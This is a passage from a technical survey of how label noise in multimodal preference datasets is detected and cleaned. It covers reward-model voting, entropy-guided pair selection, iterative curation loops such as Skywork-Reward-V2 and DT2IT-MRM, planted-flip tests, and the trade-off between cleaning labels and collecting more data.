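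One reason reward models share errors is that they often start from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task from five pretraining runs, with five fine-tuning runs each. When one model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run rated its picks more highly than models from other runs did, so they shared some of its errors. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning, but some errors appeared in every model. The ten voters in Wang and colleagues' experiment shared both a pretrained model and a dataset, which made them especially likely to share errors.

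Voters trained on the same data can also learn the same biases. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) were all trained on the Skywork text dataset, in which several superficial features are unevenly split between chosen and rejected responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a response matches the style of particular language models. Those model families are common in public preference data, so voters may favour styles that were common in their training data. Yeh and Li's six voters come from two model families, with three based on Gemma 2 and three on Llama 3 models. The reward model that scored the results is also based on Llama 3, so it may have rewarded some of the voters' biases.

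Measuring how much the voters disagree doesn't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a simple argument. If every voter gave two extra points to captions with invented details, the scores would be exactly the same as if those captions really were two points better and the voters made no error. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so a curator needs outside information, such as a verified answer or a human check.

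A minority opinion can look like an error for the same reason. Suppose 70% of people prefer long captions and 30% prefer short ones. An accurate reward model would learn a gap of 0.85 in favour of long captions, so every voter would give a negative gap to every pair in which someone chose the short caption. Flipping those labels, or deleting those pairs, leaves a dataset in which long captions always win. A reward model trained on it would learn to predict a preference for long captions with near-certainty, even though 30% of people prefer short ones. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints in this way, but their benchmark can't measure how often this happens because it has no verified labels.

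A small human check addresses both problems. If people re-label 200 randomly chosen suspect pairs while looking at the image, with "equally good" and "both bad" as options, the curator can estimate q to within about seven percentage points. Doing this separately for each dataset and question type matters because the same negative strength may come from a wrong answer key in one group and a difference in taste in another.

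## Model uncertainty as a sign of noise

Voting finds suspect pairs by comparing the scores of several reward models with the labels. A single generative reward model provides a different signal, which is how evenly it splits its verdict between the two responses. Measuring that split doesn't require a label.

### The entropy of a verdict

Before a generative reward model outputs its final answer, it assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Almost all the probability goes to "1" and "2". The entropy of this distribution is

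H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all tokens and p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. With two possible answers, it peaks at ln 2 = 0.693 for an even split.

Suppose the model gives the four-car answer in the train pair 95% and the six-car answer 5%. The entropy is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199. For two equally accurate captions, the split might be 55% to 45%, which gives an entropy of 0.329 + 0.359 = 0.688, close to the maximum.

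A model that is 95% sure of the six-car answer also has an entropy of 0.199, because entropy measures how sure the model is, not whether it agrees with the label.

### Entropy-guided training

Yang and colleagues use answer-token entropy to choose training pairs for a generative reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. **Fine-tuning.** A strong reasoning model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges pairs from five public datasets without access to the labels. It gets up to three attempts per pair. Yang and colleagues keep the first reasoning trace with a verdict that matches the label, and drop the pair if there is none. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 of these traces.
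2. **Scoring.** The fine-tuned model judges 17,000 hard pairs, and they record the entropy of each verdict.
3. **Selection.** They keep the 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy, about 15% of the set.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains on these pairs for 20 passes, each ordered from lowest to highest entropy. A correctly formatted output earns 2 points if its verdict matches the label and its reasoning supports the verdict, 1 point if the verdict matches but the reasoning doesn't support it, and 0.5 points if the verdict contradicts the label.

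Only the middle two steps work without labels. The first step removes a pair if the strong model contradicts its label three times. The last step rewards agreement with the label, so if a reversed label remains in the data, an accurate verdict earns 0.5 points and a wrong one can earn 2.

The finished model averaged 82.4% on the three benchmarks, 3.9 points above the published average of R1-Reward, whose scores fell sharply in a later re-evaluation.

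### Why accuracy falls as entropy rises

Yang and colleagues sorted 80,000 preference pairs into bins by entropy and measured how often the model's prediction matched the label. The match rate fell clearly from the low-entropy bins to the high-entropy ones. They conclude that entropy is a reliable proxy for both difficulty and annotation noise.

The trend would appear even if every label were correct, so it supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A well-calibrated model is right on 95% of its 95/5 verdicts and 55% of its 55/45 verdicts. The table shows the results such a model would produce with clean labels and with 20% of the labels flipped at random.

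| Verdict | Entropy | Matches with clean labels | Matches with 20% flipped | Share of mismatches in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| 75/25 | 0.56 | 75% | 65% | 43% |
| 55/45 | 0.69 | 55% | 53% | 23% |

Random flips barely change the match rate in the most uncertain row but lower it by 18 points in the most confident row. A wrong label is therefore easiest to recognise when the model confidently predicts the opposite, yet selecting pairs by low entropy keeps those pairs. Deleting high-entropy pairs removes noise only if wrong labels are concentrated among them.

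### What selection and sorting each contributed

Yang and colleagues tested each step on VL-RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Reasoning | Hallucination | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.72 | 74.23 | 58.56 | 69.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on all 17,000 pairs | 68.77 | 76.50 | 54.70 | 71.37 |
| On the 2,500 selected pairs | 84.54 | 68.49 | 58.56 | 71.13 |
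| On the selected pairs, sorted | 88.33 | 76.50 | 60.20 | 77.15 |

Selection alone matched the full set's overall accuracy with about 15% of the data, which reduces computation. Accuracy increased to 77.15% only with sorting.

Training on all 17,000 pairs and training on only the selected pairs gave similar overall scores, 71.37% and 71.13%, but the results differed widely by category. The scores cover 317 reasoning, 749 hallucination and 181 general pairs. With selection, the model judged 50 more reasoning pairs and 7 more general pairs correctly, but 60 fewer hallucination pairs, which put hallucination accuracy below its level before reinforcement learning. Sorting then added 75 correct judgments, 60 of them on hallucination pairs, so it mainly recovered the accuracy that selection had lost.

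Without a result for sorting all 17,000 pairs, we can't tell whether selection helps the sorted model at all or whether the training order accounts for the whole gain. The tables also give only one result per setting, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

The comparison with other ways of choosing 2,500 pairs is also hard to interpret. Selection by entropy scored 77.15%, compared with 69.77% for random selection and 68.61% for selection by accuracy. The entropy score comes from the sorted run, but Yang and colleagues don't state whether they sorted the other two sets. If they didn't, the fair score for entropy is 71.13%, and its lead over random selection shrinks from 92 test pairs to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

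The accuracy baseline is also flawed because it selects the pairs the model got right least often. These are the hardest pairs and the ones most likely to have wrong labels, so its low score is unsurprising. A fairer test of label-based selection would use the pairs with the highest accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also trained on 2,500 pairs with entropy near the median and on the 2,500 with the highest entropy. These models scored 68.00% and 68.97%, respectively, slightly below the 69.29% from fine-tuning alone, so the uncertain pairs did not help this model. But the highest-entropy pairs did not lower the score more than the median-entropy pairs, which would be expected if noise rose steadily with entropy.

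### Hard pairs and wrong labels

The 17,000 pairs follow a selection method that mixes difficulty with label noise. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge 200,000 labelled pairs. For reinforcement learning, they used the pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the label, or failed three times. They describe these pairs as harder because the two answers are more alike. But GPT-4o also counts as failing when it is right and the label is wrong. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so it probably contradicted the label every time on many of these pairs.

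In a set like this, a confident verdict from the fine-tuned model can reflect clear evidence for the label or clear evidence against it, and entropy is the same in both cases.

Text experiments suggest that hard pairs and mislabelled pairs overlap but are far from identical. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty by training models on half of a dataset and computing their loss on the other half. Training answering models on the hardest pairs made them worse, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. Flipping helps only when well over half of the labels are wrong, so a substantial minority could still be wrong.

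The effect of model size is stronger evidence for difficulty. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A wrong label stays wrong however large the model is, so some of the pairs that hurt the small model were probably correctly labelled but too hard for it, although larger models may also tolerate noise better. In these experiments, most of the gain came from excluding hard pairs and sorting added little, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. The two teams trained different kinds of model, so the results don't directly conflict, but they make it risky to generalise from either.

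*REAL* (2024) had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs and found more wrong labels among pairs with similar responses than among pairs with dissimilar ones. Deleting difficult pairs therefore removes some noise, but it can also discard useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps these pairs and trains the answering model to imitate the chosen response instead of contrasting it with the rejected one.

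A curator can separate some hard pairs from unanswerable ones by reducing the uncertainty that comes from the model's own limits. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) recommends augmenting the training data, which should raise confidence on examples that were rare or hard, but not on those whose features don't determine the label. For preference pairs, a stronger judge or a sharper image could serve the same purpose. If a better view of the train makes the verdict confident, the pair was hard, but if the verdict is still split between two captions, they are probably a near-tie. The curator still has to compare the verdict with the label to find a reversal.

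### Adding the label back

Experiments on image classification show how much it matters to compare a model's prediction with the given label. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, gave some training images random wrong labels and tested which signals could find them. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so guessing scores 0.50. Four uncertainty measures that ignored the label scored 0.49 to 0.50. The loss on the given label scored 0.85 on photographs of objects and 0.95 on house numbers.

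Changing a label doesn't change the image, so a model that recognises a cat still predicts "cat" with high confidence when the label is "dog". Loss worked less well as noise increased, with its scores falling to 0.70 and 0.86 in the noisiest setting, because the model had started to learn the wrong labels.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, combine the two signals. They count entropy as positive when the model's prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then sum it over all 150 training passes. A hard but correctly labelled image tends to start negative and turn positive, while a mislabelled one stays negative. With 20% of labels wrong, adding the sign raised the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 45.1% to 59.4% on skin images and from 61.5% to 78.2% on prostate tissue.

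For a single verdict on a preference pair, plain loss is better than signed entropy. If a model contradicts the label by 95 to 5, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and the signed entropy is −0.199. If it contradicts the label by 55 to 45, the loss is 0.80 and the signed entropy is −0.688. Signed entropy therefore wrongly ranks the hesitant contradiction as more suspicious.

### Confident verdicts that are still wrong

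Using uncertainty to detect noise assumes that a model's probabilities reflect how often it is right. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports that multimodal models tend to be overconfident, and Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found the same for LLM judges in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Written reasoning adds to the problem. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on text pairs. The standard deviation averaged 0.065 when GPT-4o answered directly and 0.002 when it reasoned first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a more extreme case in fact-checking. Across 279 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict's probability never fell below 0.99998 (an entropy of about 0.0002), because the model's reasoning had settled the question before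 it gave the verdict.

Yang and colleagues got higher accuracy when they selected pairs by the entropy of the answer token alone (77.15%) than by the average entropy of all tokens in the response, including the reasoning (69.37%), or by the product of the two (74.34%). They suggest that averaging over a long text dilutes the signal. Much of the entropy in a long text also comes from choices of phrasing that are unrelated to the verdict.

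Sampling several reasoning traces and counting their verdicts avoids both problems. If six of ten verdicts favor the first answer, the split is 60/40, even if each trace ends in near-certainty. The traces should cover both orders of the answers, because a judge that gives 95% to whichever answer comes first looks confident in each order but averages 50/50 across the two. This method requires ten or more verdicts per pair instead of one.

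### Testing with planted flips

Yang and colleagues didn't test their method on labels they knew to be wrong. A simple test would flip 20% of the 17,000 labels (3,400) at random. If the scoring model hasn't trained on the flipped labels, the 2,500 selected pairs would contain about 500 flips, still 20%, because entropy doesn't depend on the labels.

A test that separates noise from difficulty needs pairs with verified labels, divided into easy and hard groups. The experimenter flips the same share of labels in each group and records three measures used in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026): the share of flipped pairs that the method flags, the share of clean pairs that it wrongly flags, and the share of flagged pairs that are flipped. A method that detects noise flags flipped easy pairs but not clean hard ones, while a method that detects difficulty flags the clean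 hard pairs and misses the flipped easy ones. Training one model without the flipped pairs and another without an equal number of clean hard pairs would then show which deletion produces the gain.

Uniform flips are also unrealistic. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), each pair's chance of a flip depends on its features. If flips are more common among near-ties, entropy should help identify some of them.

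In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) planted both flips and ties in text data. During DPO training, their method compares the model's preference for the chosen response with the recent average over other pairs. A preference far above the average supports the label, one far below it suggests a flip, and one close to it suggests a tie. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time. When they replaced 30% of the pairs with ties, the model trained with PLC-DPO beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the same data in 68.5% of comparisons, up from 58.3% without added ties. They warn that errors shared by the model and its starting version can still mislead the method.

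Random label flips can't test for shared errors of this kind. In the VLFeedback pair where GPT-4V missed the clock, a reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels may confidently make the same mistake, in which case both the entropy and the loss are low. An experimenter could test for such errors by reversing every label in one recognisable group, such as questions about small background objects, before fine-tuning. The model would probably learn the reversed preference, and its predictions would match the wrong labels. A curator who sends only uncertain or contradicted pairs to human checkers would therefore miss the whole group, but checking a random sample of the confident pairs against their images would catch it.

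## Iterative curation with the reward model itself

Finding bad labels requires a good reward model, which must itself be trained on good labels. In iterative curation, a curator trains a reward model on the cleanest data available, uses it to clean more data, trains a better model on the result, and repeats.

### Skywork-VL Reward

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues used one turn of this cycle to build a model called Skywork-VL Reward. They pooled LLaVA-Critic-113k, RLAIF-V and a text-only dataset of 80,000 pairs, then cleaned the pool in three steps:

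1. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, compared the labels with GPT-4o's judgments, and discarded pairs with an ambiguous or low-confidence preference. About 200,000 pairs remained.
2. They trained a first reward model on these pairs and used it to score the whole dataset.
3. Where the chosen response scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen response. After this step, 150,000 pairs remained.

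They then added human-labelled comparisons of long reasoning answers. The final set has about 190,000 pairs, some 70% of them with images.

Labels that two sources agree on can be more accurate than either source alone, as with the agreement between listwise and pointwise scores in the DT2IT-MRM pipeline. This may help explain why the finished reward model outscored GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, scoring 73.1% against 65.8% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues object that GPT-4o's ability limits this method. The scores suggest the limit isn't strict, although errors that both sources share still pass the filter.

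They also object to the cost, because GPT-4o has to judge every pair. The three source datasets hold about 276,000 examples, and MMPR alone would add about three million pairs.

Reward scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, so a low score may reflect an unusual prompt rather than a poor response. The first reward model also scored pairs it had trained on, so it is likely to miss wrong labels it had memorised.

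Rewriting is an alternative to flipping and deleting. It can turn a near-tie into a clear preference if GPT-4o's new answer is better. If GPT-4o misreads the image, the new chosen response may be worse than the rejected one, and Wang and colleagues describe no check for this.

It can also add a recognisable style. GPT-4o writes only chosen responses in this step, so a reward model could lower its loss by favouring GPT-4o's phrasing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained a small scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model, using human captions as chosen responses and a model's captions of the same images as rejected ones. The resulting reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When used to pick the best of several captions, it chose ones with more invented content in every test.

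They avoid this by changing one fact in a caption, such as the color of a fence from red to blue, while keeping the author, length and style the same. A large reward model trained on mixed data has more to learn from than their small layer did, so the damage in Skywork-VL Reward is probably much milder.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the reward model responds strongly to wording. Two answers to a geometry question use the same formula and reach the same correct result, but one scores 5.86 and the other −15.5. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the quality of reasoning and fault the second answer for repeating "wait", but the first answer also contains the word several times. GPT-4o's rewriting may not have contributed to this gap, since the training data also included human judgments of reasoning answers. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model without the rewriting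 step, so its effect is unknown.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: a loop anchored in human labels

Two months later, another team at the same company published a much larger loop for text data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The main difference from the earlier loop is that human-verified labels guide every round.

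The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people. They then looked for unverified pairs similar to the ones it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human label, the search returns

- 8 similar pairs if p is at most 0.5, which means the model got the pair wrong, and
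- 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, if p is higher.

A human-labelled pair with p = 0.6 therefore adds four new pairs, while a pair with p = 0.9 adds one. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a recorded label, the pair needed no new annotation. Language models judged only the mismatches, to keep costs down. Liu and colleagues also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They used it in a second filter, which kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling.

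To check the filter, people judged random samples of the labels it kept and the labels it flipped.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Flipping would have left about 40% of the flipped labels wrong with the older models, but it left only about 8% wrong with the best and gold models together. The other 92% were wrong before flipping, so flipping is a better choice than deletion. Liu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model on the 26 million curated pairs and another that also used flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million. Adding the flipped pairs raised the average score on seven text benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

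They also ran the first stage's loop without human guidance, using only the best reward model and language-model judges. The table shows average benchmark scores for an earlier version of the data.

| Round | No curation | Filtered, with people | Filtered and flipped, with people | Filtered, without people | Filtered and flipped, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
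| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

The loop without people improved by about three points over eight rounds, while the full version with people improved by ten. Flipping added four points in the last round with people and almost nothing without them. Most of the gain therefore depended on labels from outside the loop.

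The quality of the human annotation also mattered. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting annotators use search engines and language models to check facts raised it to 3.2. Language models that filtered the data without human examples added 0.1 points, which may be due to chance.

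The labeling cost was moderate. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 US cents per label. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and at most about $82,000. Labeling examples with images would probably cost more, because each of these labels took at most five minutes, less than the average for MM-RLHF's questions with long answers.

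### The DT2IT-MRM loop

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the loop to multimodal data without human annotators. They started with a reward model trained on 470,000 initial pairs, most of which GPT-5.2 had labelled with access to a reference answer. The other 133,000 came from datasets in which humans chose the better of two generated images.

They clean a dataset in three steps:

1. **Vote.** Several reward models score every pair. Among the pairs with negative preference strength, meaning that the models on average prefer the rejected response, the half with the lowest values get their labels flipped.
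2. **Compare.** The current reward model scores both responses. If it agrees with the label, including a label that the vote has just flipped, the pair stays.
3. **Ask.** Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs, each in both orders to reduce position bias. The majority decides the label, and a tie deletes the pair.

One round of the loop uses this procedure twice:

1. Collect new public datasets.
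2. Clean them with the reward model from the previous round.
3. Add them to the previous training set and train an interim reward model.
4. Clean the whole enlarged set again with the interim model, this time without the vote.
5. Train the round's final reward model on the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds. The first added RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, and the second added WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF.

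### Four pairs in the loop

Suppose half of a dataset's negative strengths are below −0.7 and three judges give two votes each. The following pairs and numbers are invented.

| Pair | Recorded label | Preference strength | After the vote | Current model's gap | Judges' votes for the label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Wrong | −2.1 | Flipped | 1.8 | Not asked | Corrected |
| Chairs | Wrong | −0.3 | Unchanged | −0.9 | 1 of 6 | Corrected |
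| Beach | Near-tie | 0.1 | Unchanged | −0.2 | 3 of 6 | Deleted |
| Street | Wrong | 0.8 | Unchanged | 1.1 | Not asked | Kept, still wrong |

The bus in the first image has the number 42, but the label marks an answer that says 24 as the better one. The models' votes are clearly for 42, so the label is flipped. The current model also scores the answer that says 42 higher.

In the second pair, the room has five chairs, but the label marks "six" as the better answer. Five of the six judges' votes go to "five", which is not enough to flip the label, but the current model also ranks "five" higher.

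The third pair has two equally accurate captions of a beach. The current model scores the rejected caption slightly higher and the judges split evenly, so curation removes the pair.

In the street pair, the label ranks the more detailed caption higher, even though it mentions a traffic light that isn't in the photo. The voting models and the current model all favour detail, so none of them checks the captions against the image. Training on this label makes the interim model even less likely to contradict it in the second cleaning.

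The comparison step provides some protection against bad flips. If the voting models wrongly flip a correct label, the current model may contradict the new label, and the pair then goes to the judges. A bad flip gets through only if the current model or the judges make the same mistake as the voters.

Always flipping half of the negative pairs is a crude rule, because the right share depends on how many of them are mislabeled. In Anthropic-HH, the rule would flip about an eighth of the dataset, which seems cautious compared with the fifth that Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped with good results. But in a very clean dataset, most negative pairs would be negative because the voters were wrong, and the rule would still flip half of them.

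The number of requests saved depends on how often the current model contradicts a label, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. If it contradicted 15% of the roughly 472,000 public pairs, three judges voting in both orders would need about 425,000 requests, compared with 2.8 million if they judged every pair. The loop would then use about as many requests as asking a single judge once about each pair, but the doubtful pairs would get six votes each. The second cleaning would add some more.

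### What the loop gained

The ablation compares four reward models by overall accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| Initial pairs and all five public datasets, uncleaned | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| After round one | 869,000 | 80.0% |
| After round two | 929,000 | 80.5% |

Adding the uncleaned public data lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, or about 240 of the 6,128 test pairs, although mean accuracy rose slightly. After cleaning, the same five datasets raised overall accuracy by 1.1 points. The 5.0-point difference between cleaned and uncleaned data, about 306 test pairs, is too large to be sampling error.

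The final training set is only 13,000 pairs (1.4%) smaller than the uncleaned one, so the loop kept or relabelled nearly everything. By comparison, the filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* set aside 14 million of 40 million pairs. The 5-point gain probably comes mainly from changed labels, because the 13,000 deleted pairs could explain it only if they were extraordinarily harmful. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, or how many of the changes came from the vote and how many from the judges. They also don't name the voting models, so readers can't assess how likely these models are to share errors.

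The value of repetition is also unclear. The second round raised accuracy by 0.5 points, or about 31 test pairs. If the two models' results differed on a tenth of the test pairs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 25 pairs. The second round also added two new datasets, including the human-labelled MM-RLHF, so the gain may come from the new data rather than a better filter. A single round on all five datasets would have distinguished between these explanations.

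No run tests the parts of the cleaning procedure separately either. A simpler method might have achieved most of the gain, such as flipping alone, deleting every pair that the current model contradicts, or sending contradicted pairs to judges without a vote. The second cleaning also covers the initial 470,000 pairs, so part of the improvement could come from corrections to those.

The first reward model learned largely from GPT-5.2's labels, although Zhang and colleagues present the loop as free from the limits of proprietary models. The reward model's overall accuracy is 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.2's, probably in large part because GPT-5.2 had reference answers when labelling the training pairs but not during the benchmarks.

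### How a model entrenches its own errors

The street pair kept its wrong label because the loop checks only labels that differ from the current model's predictions.

Suppose 1,000 pairs each compare an accurate caption with one that contains an invented object. The current model learns whichever preference most of the labels support and applies it to every pair. The judges pick the accurate caption in 60% of pairs, pick the wrong one in 30%, and tie on 10%. The table shows the share of wrong labels in this group before and after one cleaning.

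| Wrong labels at the start | Judges check only contradicted labels | Judges check every label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 55% | 72% | 33% |

In the first row, the model learns to prefer accurate captions. It contradicts the 200 wrong labels, and the judges correct 120 of them, uphold 60 and tie on 20. Selective checking works much better here than having mediocre judges check every label, because it leaves the 800 correct labels untouched.

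In the second row, the model learns to prefer invented objects, so it agrees with the 550 wrong labels and contradicts the 450 correct ones. The judges uphold 270 of the contradicted labels, reverse 135 and tie on 45, which leaves 685 wrong labels and 270 correct ones. The same judges improved the first group, but they make this one worse because they see only its correct labels.

The loop therefore strengthens the majority preference within each group that the model can recognise. If errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, the majority is right and the loop removes noise. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024), a theoretical study of classifiers, proves that retraining a model on its own predicted labels can raise accuracy when every label has the same chance of being wrong. Retraining only on examples whose given label matches the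 prediction, which resembles the comparison step here, also worked well in its experiments. The proof doesn't cover that variant, or errors that are more common in some groups than in others.

Research on models that reward themselves describes the same danger. In one common method, a model answers a question several times and rewards the answers that match the majority. Suppose six of ten answers agree on a wrong result, three are right and one is wrong in a different way. The method rewards the six wrong answers but not the three right ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) derives this result and notes that stronger agreement on a mistake makes the bias worse. In its experiments on arithmetic, reward errors accumulated over training when a single model supplied the rewards.

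Some safeguards make it easier to undo early mistakes:

- *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences from a few labels, discards the reward model's own labels after each round and generates new ones. It also restarts the reward model from random values, and uses only real labels to calibrate its confidence.
- *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a generative reward model on its own labels but averages them over all earlier rounds, so one bad round has less influence.

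Averaging helps with errors that vary between rounds, but not with a mistake that the model makes every time. Restarting doesn't fix such a mistake either if the data keep reinforcing it. In Zhang and colleagues' loop, changed labels carry over into the next round, and deleted pairs don't return. The interim model also checks pairs that it has just trained on. Training one model on each half of the data and using it to check the other half would make memorised labels less likely to pass. Light training may also help, since models tend to learn clean patterns before they fit the noise, as *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) notes. Zhang and colleagues train for only one pass over the data.

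Correcting a consistent error requires information from outside the loop. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people provide this information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) suggests that a small number of well-chosen labels can help a lot. In its reinforcement learning experiments, wrong labels from the model itself were the main cause of training collapse. Correcting the labels that most distorted the training signal improved the results, but training still collapsed when the labels to correct were chosen in other ways.

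Automatic checks can also supply outside information. In a later experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues used simple verification programs to label captions from the models they wanted to improve, then retrained the reward model on those labels. Captions picked by the retrained reward model scored 5.1 points lower on a standard measure of invented objects than those from the unassisted models, but the reward model's benchmark scores also fell.

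The initial pairs partly anchor the DT2IT-MRM loop because their labels relied on reference answers. But the second cleaning can change these labels, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention giving the judges the reference answers. Models that have only the image could then overturn a label that GPT-5.2 assigned after seeing the answer. Leaving pairs with a reliable reference answer out of the second cleaning would preserve the anchor.

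### Mixing in unfiltered data

Another option is to keep some of the data the filter rejects. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, tested this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Noise here means a caption that doesn't fit its image.

Researchers trained a CLIP model on 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the web. At regular intervals, the model scored every pair by how well the caption matched the image. The top-scoring 30% then got twice the sampling weight of the rest, which raised their share of the training examples from 30% to about 46%. The other pairs stayed in the mix, so the model could still learn from difficult examples it had scored low early on and select them later.

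The table compares this method with a selection made by OpenAI's larger CLIP model, which had already trained on other data. All models trained for the same number of steps, and the scores are percentages.

| Training data | Average over 38 tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Only the pairs selected by OpenAI's model | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| All pairs, with OpenAI's selection added again | 19.6 | 9.8 |
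| Self-filtering, best 30% doubled | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| New model trained on the final self-filtered mix | 19.7 | 9.9 |

Training only on selected pairs worked best in short runs, but its advantage disappeared as training continued, and it ended up worse than using no filter. Mixing the selected pairs with all the data gave the best results overall, and the model's own selection worked about as well as that of OpenAI's model. On a dataset ten times as large, the mix also beat training only on the model's own selection.

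The gains are small. The difference in average score between self-filtering and no filtering is smaller than the variation between training runs, which is about one point. The improvement on ImageNet is more convincing because those scores varied by only about 0.1 points.

Repeated filtering can also be less effective than training for longer. In another experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in turn, each from scratch on the 30% of pairs that the previous model rated highest. Average scores rose from 13.5 to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6, but a single model trained on all the data for the same total number of steps reached 18.4. The filtered data improved each round, but restarting lost more than filtering gained. This result may not hold for preference pairs, because a reward model that trains longer on reversed labels has more opportunity to memorise them.

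Mixing the cleaned and original datasets also works differently for preference pairs than for image-caption pairs. A caption that doesn't fit its image is mostly a distraction, whereas a reversed label trains the reward model to prefer the worse response. If the cleaned dataset has double weight in the mix, a pair whose label the loop has flipped counts twice for the new label and once for the old. The model's best prediction for that pair is a probability of 2/3 for the new label, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Pairs with unchanged labels keep their full effect, so the mix acts like a soft label only where the loop and the original judge disagree.

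In the example with invented objects, this would reduce the share of wrong labels in the bad group from 72% to 66% and raise it in the good group from 6% to 11%. Mixing slows the drift towards the model's own preference, but it can't reverse a preference that most of the original labels already support.

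## Dataset size against label quality

Cleaning a dataset means discarding pairs or spending money that could go toward collecting more data. Whether to clean or collect more depends on how many labels are wrong and, even more, on whether the errors are random.

### What a clean pair is worth

As a rule of thumb, N pairs whose labels are randomly flipped with probability ε carry about as much information as N(1−2ε)² clean pairs.

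| Flip rate ε | Noisy pairs worth one clean pair | Share of the pairs a builder could give up to have the rest clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 19% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 36% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 64% |
| 30% | 6.3 | 84% |
| 40% | 25 | 96% |

If label noise were random, buying more labels would usually be better than cleaning them by hand. GPT-4V's ratings for VLFeedback cost Li and colleagues 0.4 US cents per instruction, or about 0.08 cents per pair. The human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* cost at least 10 cents each, or about 120 times as much. If 20% of AI labels were flipped at random, a builder would need only 2.8 of them to replace one clean label. This comparison leaves out the cost of generating the answers and of longer training. The main reason to pay for quality is that real errors are often systematic, and adding more pairs doesn't cancel systematic errors.

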